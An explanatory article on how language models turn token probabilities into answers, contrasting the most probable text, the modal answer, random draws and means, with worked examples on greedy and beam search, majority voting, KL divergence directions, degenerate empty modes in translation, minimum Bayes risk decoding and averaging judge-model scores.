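# The most probable answer and the typical answer of a language model: mode-seeking and mean-seeking decoding

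## How a language model produces a distribution of answers

A large language model can return different answers to the same question because the software that runs it usually picks each next word partly at random. If the question is asked a hundred times, one answer may come back forty times, another twenty-five times, and various others once or twice each. The probabilities of all the possible answers form the answer distribution, and the most probable answer is its mode. A single run often returns a different answer from the mode. If the answers are numbers, their average may differ from both, and may even be a number that no run would produce.

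Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. Researchers call a decoding method mode-seeking if it is meant to find the most probable output. "Mean-seeking" is a looser label for methods meant to produce an average or representative output. Both terms come from statistics, where they describe two ways of fitting one probability distribution to another.

### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

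A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

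To write a reply, the program picks one token, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back into the network, and repeats until it picks a special token that ends the reply. The probability of a complete text *y* is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given the question and everything before that token:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the example it picks "all", and in principle it produces the same text every time for the same question. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" comes up in 44% of draws and "that" in 8%. Large language models usually use sampling methods because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Each odd token is rare, but there are so many that some appear fairly often when sampling from the unaltered probabilities.

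Temperature is the most common remedy. The program divides every score by a number τ before it applies the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches 0.95, so sampling is close to greedy decoding. A high temperature flattens the distribution, and at τ = 10 the four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

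Temperature acts on single tokens, but each token changes the context for the next, so temperature also affects whole texts and their final answers. Lowering it can even change which answer is the most probable. An answer distribution therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. *HyPER* (2026), a paper on combining many lines of reasoning, treats the distribution of texts produced by temperature, truncation and pruning as one that may differ from the distribution whose most probable answer one wants. Users do not always control these settings. In an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message for gpt-5-mini, a model from August 2025, that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1. Users of such a model see samples and cannot get a greedy run by lowering the temperature.

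### From a text to a final answer

Current models usually generate a reasoning trace, which is intermediate work such as a calculation or a plan, before answering a hard question. Developers used to elicit this with worked examples in the prompt, but now train models to do it by default. In many models, a special marker ends the trace, so a program can separate the trace from the answer. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, point out that this separation is only a convention for reading the output. The model assigns probability to the trace and answer together, as one text.

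Counting answers also requires an extraction rule, which maps each complete text to one final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) extracted arithmetic answers by taking the first number after the words "The answer is". The rule has to treat equivalent answers as equal. If it counts "0.5" and "1/2" separately, it splits the probability of one answer between two entries, and a less probable answer can rank first. Software can check whether two short mathematical answers are equal. Programs and proofs are harder to compare, as Arzhantsev and colleagues note, because two programs can implement the same algorithm with different names and structure.

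With an extraction rule *g* in place, the definition of the answer distribution is short. The probability of an answer *a* is the total probability of all the texts that end in it:

P(a) = Σ p(y), summed over every text y with g(y) = a

If the text splits into a trace *z* and an answer *a*, the same sum becomes P(a) = Σ p(z) × p(a | z), taken over all traces. Suppose a model had only three possible traces, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gave the answer 12 after them with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, respectively. The answer 12 would then have probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.40, and the most probable trace would contribute the least to that total, 0.10.

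Real models have far too many possible traces for anyone to compute this sum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens, and infinitely many texts if length is unlimited. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can easily compute the probability of one text, but can't add up the probabilities of all the texts that share an answer. The sum is unnecessary if the model answers immediately in a single token. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks for the sentiment of a sentence, where one can compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. After a reasoning trace, the same comparison gives only p(a | z), the probabilities given that one trace, and leaves out all the other traces the model might have produced.

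The remaining option is to run the model repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. In *Certified Self-Consistency*, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) treat each run as an independent draw from the answer distribution. The true probabilities are unknown, so one can only estimate them from the draws.

### The mode, the typical answer and the majority vote

A made-up example shows how far apart the different summaries of an answer distribution can lie. A model receives a word problem whose correct answer is 12, and its answers have these probabilities:

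| Answer | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 0.40 | 4.80 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| each integer from 101 to 120 | 0.01 each, 0.20 together | 22.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 32.15 |

The mode, or modal answer, is 12, which is also the correct answer. The model produces it in fewer than half of its runs, but someone who knew the distribution and always reported its mode would be right every time on this question. If the correct answer were 15, they would be wrong every time.

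The typical answer is what a single random run returns, so it varies from run to run. It is 12 with probability 0.40, 15 with probability 0.25, and one of twenty stray numbers above 100 with probability 0.20. Over many runs its accuracy is 40%. The typical answer is different from the arithmetic mean, which is 32.15 here, a value the model never returns. The twenty stray answers account for more than two thirds of the mean.

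"Typical" has another meaning in information theory, where a typical text is, roughly, one whose negative log-probability is close to the average for the distribution. *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to explain which texts people find natural. Typicality in this sense is a property of a text's probability and does not depend on any final answer.

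Greedy decoding fits none of these definitions. It produces one fixed text with one answer, and the table does not determine which answer that is. It could be 15 or even 107. The same is true of the answer at the end of the most probable complete text.

The mode can't be looked up, so people estimate it by majority vote. Wang and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 under the name self-consistency. They sampled several texts (40 per question in their main experiments), discarded the traces, and returned the answer that occurred most often. Despite the name "majority vote", the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. In a hundred runs of the example, 12 would collect about 40 votes and 15 about 25, so 12 would very probably win without a majority. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan explain that the probability that the vote returns the mode tends to 1 as the number of runs grows,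 if the runs are independent and no two answers tie as the most probable, but with only a few runs the vote can easily return a different answer.

### Where "mode-seeking" and "mean-seeking" come from

Let *p* be a complicated probability distribution and *q* a simpler one that a statistician adjusts until it resembles *p*. A standard measure of the remaining mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

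KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence between two distributions *p* and *q* is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and it generally changes when *p* and *q* are swapped. The forward direction, KL(p‖q), is weighted by *p*. Its penalty grows without limit as *q* approaches zero anywhere *p* has some probability, so the best *q* spreads out to cover everything *p* covers. The reverse direction, KL(q‖p), is weighted by *q* and heavily penalises a *q* that puts probability where *p* has almost none. The best *q* then tends to concentrate on one region where *p* is high and give little probability to the others.

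*Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) illustrates the difference by fitting a single bell curve *q* to a distribution *p* that has two humps. The forward fit matches the mean and variance of *p*. For two equal humps of variance 1, centred at −5 and 5, that gives a curve with variance 26 that peaks at 0, where *p* has almost no probability. The reverse fit covers one of the humps. Minka described this behaviour as mode-seeking, but noted that in its strongest form it selects the region with the largest total probability, which does not always contain the tallest peak.

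The Graduate Descent blog post *KL-Divergence as an Objective Function* uses "mean-seeking" for the forward direction and "mode-seeking" for the reverse. The first name suits the word problem above, because a bell curve fitted to its answers in the forward direction would be centred at their mean, 32.15.

Both names describe tendencies that have exceptions. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used reverse KL to fit a single bell curve to a mixture of two, and the result stretched across both. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) studied distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". Its analysis indicates that reverse KL can lose its mode-seeking bias when the gap between student and teacher is too large, but its language model experiments did not show this effect on average.

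The same terms came to be used for language models because of how they are trained. Training a model to predict the next token of a large body of text amounts to minimising forward KL from that text to the model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the training loss heads towards infinity if the model gives almost no probability to a passage that occurs in the data, so the model learns to keep some probability on a very wide range of texts. In distillation, according to *KDFP* (2026), students trained with forward KL give diverse but sometimes nonsensical responses, while students trained with reverse KL are less varied and can be highly accurate.

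Meister and colleagues use "mode-seeking" in a simpler sense, which involves no fitting, for decoding methods that produce high-probability text. One example is beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial texts at each step and extends them. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, connect the two senses. They argue that training should capture everything in the data, which suits the mean-seeking forward direction, and that decoding should return only the good part, which calls for the mode-seeking reverse direction. In both papers the output is a whole text. The most probable text does not necessarily give the most probable answer, because an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that give it.

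A model trained with forward KL, a mean-seeking objective, still returns a single draw from a broad distribution rather than its mean, so no run on the word problem returns 32.15. For final answers, "mode-seeking" clearly refers to aiming for the most probable answer, 12. "Mean-seeking" is ambiguous because it can refer literally to reporting the mean, 32.15, or loosely to reporting one representative draw, which is 12 only 40% of the time.

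## Greedy text, most probable text and most probable answer

"The model's most likely answer" can mean the answer that greedy decoding gives, the modal answer, or the answer at the end of the sequence mode, which is the most probable complete text, including the reasoning.

A model that takes only two steps is enough to separate them. Suppose it writes one reasoning step, which is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and then gives an answer. After A it answers X with probability 0.4, Y with probability 0.35 and Z with probability 0.25. After B it answers W with probability 0.7 and Y with probability 0.3. It can produce five complete texts:

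| Text | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, then X | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.24 |
| A, then Y | 0.6 × 0.35 | 0.21 |
| A, then Z | 0.6 × 0.25 | 0.15 |
| B, then W | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.28 |
| B, then Y | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.12 |

Greedy decoding picks A, which has a probability of 0.6 against 0.4 for B, and then picks X. The most probable text is "B, then W", with a probability of 0.28, but greedy decoding can't reach it after picking A. The most probable answer is Y, because two texts end in it and their probabilities add up to 0.33. Neither of them is among the two most probable texts. A majority vote over enough runs would return Y.

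Lowering the temperature sharpens each step separately, which here favors X over Y. At a temperature of 0.5, X becomes the most probable answer, with 0.32 against 0.29 for Y. Near zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding and returns X almost every time. One can instead raise the probability of each whole text to a power and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) explains that this "power distribution" concentrates on the sequence mode as the power grows, so here it would return W. To concentrate on Y, one has to add up the probabilities of the texts that give each answer before sharpening, as Arzhantsev and colleagues propose.

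Beam search is the usual way to look for the sequence mode. The beam width is the number of partial texts the program keeps at each step. With a width of 1, beam search is the same as greedy decoding. With a width of 2, the program in the example keeps both A and B, compares all five complete texts, and returns "B, then W".

In a longer text, a partial text that drops out of the beam can't come back, even if its continuation would have made it the most probable of all. Beam search usually finds more probable texts than greedy decoding, but *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that it does not guarantee the most probable one. A wider beam reduces the risk but takes more computation. Beam search doesn't look for the modal answer at any width, because it ranks individual texts and never adds up the probabilities of texts that share an answer.

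### Why the most probable text can be unlike ordinary texts

If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result of each toss. The probability of that sequence is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so nobody should expect ever to see it. A particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about eleven million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of about 8%. About 97% of runs contain between 50 and 70 heads.

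Something similar happens in long texts, although tokens, unlike coin tosses, depend on each other. A text made only of likely choices can be the most probable one, yet nearly every real text contains occasional unlikely choices. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* uses the law of large numbers to show that, for repeated independent draws, sequences close to the most probable one become exponentially rarer as length grows.

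The coin example shows that the most probable text can be unusual, but not that it is bad. For language, Meister and colleagues describe a "probability–quality paradox", in which people's ratings of texts rise with probability up to a point and then fall. They propose that text seems human when it is typical in the information-theoretic sense, meaning that its information content (its negative log-probability) is close to the model's average. Text with much less information is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow. In the coin example, 100 heads carry 74 bits of information, whereas an average run of 100 flips carries 97.

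Meister and colleagues tested this on stories from GPT-2 and news summaries from BART, two small models by current standards. For each task and decoding method, they collected ratings of 200 texts from five people. Stories whose information content was within one standard deviation of the model's average received significantly higher ratings than the rest. The worst-rated stories tended to carry too little information, which means they were too probable. Meister and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

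### Empty translations: a finding from 2019 and 2020

The most striking measurements of sequence modes come from older, dedicated translation systems that were far smaller than today's language models and wrote no reasoning trace. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) found the exact sequence mode of an English-to-German system for each of 2,169 sentences.

Their search works because each added token makes a text less probable. The program follows one translation to its end and records its probability. It then explores the alternatives, abandoning any partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far. The best complete translation when the search ends must be the most probable one.

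| Method | BLEU score | Sentences for which it missed the sequence mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that for more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the token that ends the text. This was almost always the case for sentences longer than 40 tokens. Even with their strongest system, the empty translation was the most probable one for 25.8% of sentences. Beam search gave acceptable results only because it usually failed to find the most probable translation. Widening the beam to 100 found a few more of these translations, and quality dropped because the output became too short.

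Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, but many of the most probable ones were still much too short. The most probable translations were good when their length was fixed to that of the human translation. Exact search then scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same sentences, roughly half of the test set.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, asked how much probability these top translations have. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions, and drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence. On the English–German test sentences, the distinct translations among the 1,000 together covered 7% to 9% of the probability on average. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had much less training data, they covered less than 1%. For 47%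 of the sentences translated from English into German, no translation came up twice.

The beam search output itself appeared among the 1,000 draws for fewer than half of the English–German test sentences, and for only 5% to 8% of the Nepali and Sinhala ones. Empty translations appeared at least once for 3% to 33% of test sentences, depending on the language, and then usually only once in the 1,000 draws. An empty translation can therefore be the most probable text and still almost never occur. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the mode has so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary", and that its faults are weak evidence about the rest of the distribution. For example, the random translations had about the right length, whereas beam search tended to produce shorter ones.

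However, single random translations scored lower than beam search on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation. They averaged 22.4 on the test sentences, and beam search averaged 28.6. Eikema and Aziz recommended choosing the sample most similar to the others, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding.

### Competing explanations for bad modes

Researchers disagree about why the most probable text is so often degenerate, meaning empty, repetitive or copied from the input. Meister and colleagues hypothesize that people aim for a certain amount of information when they write or speak. If so, even a perfect model of human text would give its highest probability to something unnaturally predictable, and bad modes would be inherent in language. Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, doubts that language models must have this problem,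 because grammar-correction models are known to have good modes.

Stahlberg and Byrne instead blamed the translation model, since a good one should not rank an empty translation above every real one. In a position paper that reports no experiments, Eikema suggests how such errors could arise. Training data usually contain only one continuation of any given passage, so a network has to treat different passages as alike to learn from them. If it treats "He painted the old" like "She looked at the colorful", "sky" gains some probability after both. Over a long text, many small errors of this kind would spread probability across a huge number of texts and leave little for each good one.

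*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2024) argues that even a perfectly trained model will have bad modes if its training data contain a few repeated bad examples. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A perfect model then gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output a probability of ε/10, so a bad output becomes the mode only if ε is more than 1/3. But the abstract of a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, which would lower the threshold to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, the mode would be bad, but sampling would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion draws.

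Other kinds of noise add errors to samples but not to the mode. If each word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling error, a typical sample contains about ten errors, and only about one sample in 38,000 contains none. But the most probable story has no errors, because the correct spelling is the most probable choice for every word. Whether the mode is better than a typical sample therefore depends on whether the errors vary or are always the same.

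To test their account, Yoshida and colleagues removed one kind of bad output by fixing the length of the translation. They used a Chinese–English translation system whose exact mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences, and searched for the most probable translation at fixed lengths of up to 12 tokens. These translations were almost always fluent and relevant when the length allowed a full sentence. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation was about five times as probable as the most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people."

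The experiment counts against the idea that all highly probable text is bad, since good text ranked just below the empty output in probability. It can't show that contaminated data caused the empty modes, because a bias towards short texts from any other source would produce the same result. Eikema also points to an earlier study in which a model preferred empty translations to human ones even though its training data contained no empty translations.

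In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) trained the same kind of network on two tasks, translation and grammar correction. A sentence usually has many good translations but few good corrections. To measure this difference, they collected several human translations or corrections of each sentence and counted the edits needed to turn one into another, relative to length.

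Translation quality was highest at a beam width of 4 and then fell sharply, whereas grammar correction levelled off at a width of about 10 without getting worse. Beam search with a width of 500 still missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences in every translation direction, but for grammar correction it never missed the mode at widths above 10. The single best correction had 40% of the probability on average, while the 1,000 best translations together rarely had half. Within each task, the top 100 candidates also had less total probability for sentences whose human versions differed more.

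Task uncertainty spreads probability over many good outputs, so each gets little, and contaminated data or model error gives some bad output slightly more. In Yoshida and colleagues' Chinese–English system, the probability of an empty translation fell slightly as sentences became longer, yet empty modes became more common, so the probability of each good translation must have fallen faster. The grammar results are strong evidence that uncertainty matters, but they don't show where the bad outputs get their probability.

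### Why short final answers mostly escape the problem

In the coin example, the remedy is to ignore the order of the tosses and report only the number of heads. The most probable result is then 60, which is typical. It is more probable than 100 because its probability is the sum over 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences, while only one sequence has 100 heads.

Summing over reasoning traces does the same for a final answer. In the earlier word problem, whose correct answer is 12, there might be 10³⁰ different texts that lead to 12, each with a probability of 4 × 10⁻³¹, while the empty text has a probability of 0.0001. The empty text is then more than 10²⁶ times as probable as any text that solves the problem, so a perfect search for the most probable text would return nothing. Summing the probabilities of all texts that lead to the same answer, however, gives 12 a probability of 0.40 and "no answer" a probability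 of 0.0001. An answer's probability is therefore not lowered by being split among many wordings, which is what makes each good translation less probable than a bad mode.

The sum has to include the reasoning traces that the model would generate. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this sum from the probability that the model assigns to an answer when it skips the reasoning, which is easy to compute but belongs to a different distribution. Pooling also requires that many texts share an answer, so it does little for essays or stories, where almost every text counts as a different output. It adds up the probabilities of wrong solutions as well as right ones, so a shared mistake can become the most probable answer.

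Empty outputs can still be a problem when they are common, as they are in some current reasoning models. In *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned nothing on 51.2% of the expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam because it reached its 16,000-token limit before it finished reasoning. The paper's voting method samples five times and discards empty outputs. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, voting tended to help more where single runs had hit the limit more often (a correlation of 0.72), and Qwen3.6-plus, which never hit the limit, gained the least.

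Part of the benefit that researchers usually credit to pooling may therefore come from ignoring unfinished runs. Discarding them gives the model's most common result among runs that produced an answer, rather than among all runs. Yoshida and colleagues similarly excluded empty translations.

### Searching for probable text in newer models

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, makes bad modes less common but does not eliminate them. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the modes of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and two instruction-tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Guanaco, for 1,000 requests. The mode was empty for 70.7% of requests with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Some of the non-empty modes were also degenerate. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 requests, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the request.

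The non-empty modes were often good. The original LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly for requests for a fact with a single answer, whereas the empty modes of Alpaca and Guanaco were mostly for open-ended questions. This fits the task-uncertainty explanation. These models date from 2023, but exact search is still impractical for long outputs. Yoshida and colleagues found that their fixed-length version took too much computation even for translations of 30 tokens, and a reasoning trace can have thousands.

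Beam search takes less computation, and its results depend on the task. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with sampling on Llama 2, before and after the model was trained for chat. The comparison on open-ended news text used MAUVE, which scores how closely a set of generated texts resembles human ones, from 0 to 100. The original model scored 41 with beam search, whose output was full of repetition, and 95 with temperature sampling. The chat model scored 71 and 84. The choice of method had less effect on the chat model because it repeated itself less and its next-token probabilities were much more concentrated.

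Beam search still works well for translation. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) reports consistently better translations from language models with a beam width of 5 than with sampling. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), wider beams brought the wording closer to the human translation but barely changed how well the meaning matched. However, the model's probabilities can be a poor guide to quality. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025), beam search at first did worse than choosing the best of ten samples. After further training brought the probabilities into line with quality, beam search roughly matched the best of 100 samples.

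When a model answers short factual questions without a reasoning trace, the text and the answer are nearly the same thing, and a few texts can hold most of the probability. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Gemma 3 4B and 2,000 trivia questions. Among ten samples per question, 30% to 50% of the shorter ones were duplicates. For 22.7% of the questions, the ten texts from beam search together held at least 84% of the probability. In such cases, one can read the most probable answer almost directly from the beam after adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer.

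Searching for probable text is much less useful when a model reasons before it answers. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) used beam search on 5,975 reasoning questions with three models of 7 billion parameters. When they ranked the partial solutions by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the tokens are on average, no wider beam did better than a width of 1. They attribute this to noise in the ranking, since comparing more candidates makes it more likely that the program will pick one whose score is too high by chance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Shi and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter chat model solved 28.8% with beam search and about 37% with a majority vote over 20 samples.

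Zenn and Geiping examined whether more probable texts are more often correct. They tested eight decoding methods on Qwen and Olmo models with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly without long reasoning. Across different questions, more probable responses were usually more likely to be correct. Across 32 responses to the same question, however, the correlation averaged about zero on every benchmark except the mathematics set MATH500. A text's probability may therefore help predict which questions a model can answer, but it is a poor guide to which of several responses to trust.

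Zenn and Geiping also found that a plain majority vote usually did better than a vote that gives more weight to more probable texts. They attribute this to the missing correlation, but the two-step example suggests a further reason. Sampling already produces each text in proportion to its probability, so weighting the votes by probability counts the probability twice. Each answer's share of the weighted vote depends on the sum of the squared probabilities of its texts, which is 0.078 for W and 0.059 for Y. With enough samples, the weighted vote would return W, the answer of the most probable text, while the plain vote would return Y.

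## When to report the mode, the median, the mean or a random draw

Which answer to report depends on the consequences of an error. On a mathematics exam with no partial credit, all wrong answers score the same, so the mode is the best choice. If a near miss is less serious than a large error, the median or the mean can be better, even if the model would never produce that value. For some purposes, such as simulating the opinions of a population, random draws are more useful than any of these.

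### From the loss to the best report

A loss function measures how bad it is to report *a* when the true value is *x*. If the true value is uncertain, the best report is the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss over the possible true values, weighted by their probabilities.

When answers are scored only as right or wrong (0–1 loss), the loss is 1 for a wrong report and 0 for a correct one. The expected loss of reporting *a* is 1 − P(a), so the best report is the mode.

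Under absolute error, the loss is the distance |*a* − *x*| between the report *a* and the value *x*. Raising *a* slightly moves it closer to every value above it and further from every value below it. This lowers the expected loss when more than half of the probability lies above *a*, so the best report is the median.

Under squared error, the loss is (a − x)², and the expected loss equals the variance of the distribution plus (a − mean)². The variance doesn't depend on *a*, so the expected loss is smallest when *a* is the mean.

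In the earlier word problem, where a fifth of the probability lies on stray answers above 100, the median is 12, the same as the mode, because 10 and 12 together have a probability of 0.55. If the true value followed the model's distribution, the expected losses would be:

| Report | Probability of being wrong | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (mode and median) | 0.60 | 20.75 | 1,950 |
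| 15 (runner-up) | 0.75 | 21.05 | 1,838 |
| 32.15 (mean) | 1.00 | 31.34 | 1,544 |
| A random draw | 0.75 | 32.82 | 3,088 |

The mean is certain to be wrong, but it has the lowest squared error because it lies closer to the stray answers above 100, and squaring gives large errors much more weight. A random draw can't beat the best fixed report under any loss, since its expected loss is the average of the expected losses of the reports it might produce.

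The mode and the median can also differ. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts how many stars a customer gave a keyboard. The model answers 1 with probability 0.3, 3 with probability 0.3 and 5 with probability 0.4. The mode is 5, the median is 3 and the mean is 3.2.

One should therefore choose the loss before making or comparing predictions. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process behind the prices and reported the mean each day, while another reported 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had a lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The informed forecaster's error fell to 0.86 when reporting the median instead.

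### Optimal for the model and optimal for the truth

These calculations treat the model's probabilities as if they were true. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan therefore describe the mode as the optimal "model-relative" prediction. In the table, for example, reporting 12 has a 0.60 risk of error only if 12 really has a 0.40 chance of being correct.

All three rules are optimal for the true distribution of outcomes for a question if the model's distribution matches it. Lukasik and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation because the loss used in next-token training is lowest at the true distribution. However, real training doesn't reach that minimum exactly, and later training to follow instructions uses other objectives.

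The mean and the mode can each be optimal even when the model's distribution doesn't fully match the true one. The mean is optimal under squared error if the model's mean is right, even if its spread is wrong. The mode is optimal under 0–1 loss if the model's most probable answer is also the one most likely to be true.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested a weaker property called calibration. A model is calibrated in their sense if its modal answers are correct as often as their probabilities imply. Modal answers with a probability of 70%, for example, would be correct 70% of the time and still wrong 30% of the time. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Reinforcement learning to follow instructions and reasoning before the answer both systematically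 broke this calibration.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Sentences have no mean or median, but the same reasoning applies to them if one can score how good a candidate text *h* would be if the ideal text were *y*. This score is the utility *u(h, y)*. Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the candidate with the highest expected utility:

h* = argmax over h of Σ p(y) × u(h, y), summed over every text y

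Nobody can add this up over all possible texts, so in practice one draws *n* samples and takes an average:

h* = argmax over h of (1/n) × [u(h, y₁) + u(h, y₂) + … + u(h, yₙ)]

The samples are usually also the candidates. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (2023) explains that the true objective is expected utility over the texts people would write, and that the model's probabilities are used in place of the unknown human probabilities.

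If the utility is 1 when two texts are identical and 0 otherwise, the expected utility of *h* is its probability, and the sampled version is the share of samples equal to *h*. If the utility compares only the final answers, the method becomes a majority vote. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses this to explain why the original self-consistency experiments worked better with random samples than with beam search outputs. Random samples, unlike beam search outputs, give an unbiased estimate of the probabilities in the formula.

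When the utility gives partial credit, the chosen text may not be the most frequent one. Suppose a model translates a sentence 20 times and produces three different translations. The utility for two translations is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words in the pair. "The train left at noon" and "The train left around noon" share four of six distinct words, so their utility is 0.67.

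| Translation | Samples | Utility against "was cancelled" | Utility against "at noon" | Utility against "around noon" | Average over 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train was cancelled | 8 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| The train left at noon | 7 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| The train left around noon | 5 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.60 |

A majority vote over exact texts returns "The train was cancelled", which appears eight times. Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns "The train left at noon", because the five samples that differ from it by one word also add substantially to its score.

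The train example bears on a disagreement about why the translation modes found in 2019 and 2020 were bad. Huang and Yuan (2023), in *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks*, argue that the most probable translation is provably optimal if the model's probabilities are accurate, so a bad mode must come from inaccurate probabilities. Eikema and Aziz blame the decision to look for the mode. Huang and Yuan's conclusion follows under 0–1 loss but not with partial credit, because the probabilities in the train example could be accurate and the most probable translation would still have the lowest expected utility.

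The result can only be as good as the utility. Bertsch and colleagues review evidence that BLEU, which scores matching word sequences, favors shorter sentences when used as the utility. COMET, a neural network that scores translations, leads to more errors in names and numbers because it is not sensitive enough to such errors. People do not always prefer the settings that score highest.

*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) also points out that choosing among samples can't return a better answer than the best sample. If the answers are numbers or have some other suitable structure, one can often calculate the optimal answer directly, even if no sample contains it. The mean of 32.15 in the word problem is one such answer. In the paper's experiments, calculated answers did better than the best choice among sampled texts.

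### Averaging the scores of a model that acts as a judge

Developers often use one language model to grade another's output, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. They usually take the most probable score or sample one. Suppose the grading model gives one response a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and another response a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 2 with probability 0.4. The most probable score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.2. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends the expected score because it distinguishes such cases.

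Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using the most probable score with using the mean score in four judge models. In one test, the judge gave each of two responses a separate score from 1 to 9, and the response with the higher score won. A tie counted as half correct. On the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench, GPT-4o agreed with the human label 84.0% of the time with the most probable score and 88.0% with the mean score. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.2% and 79.3%. The mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons across all models, prompt types and datasets.

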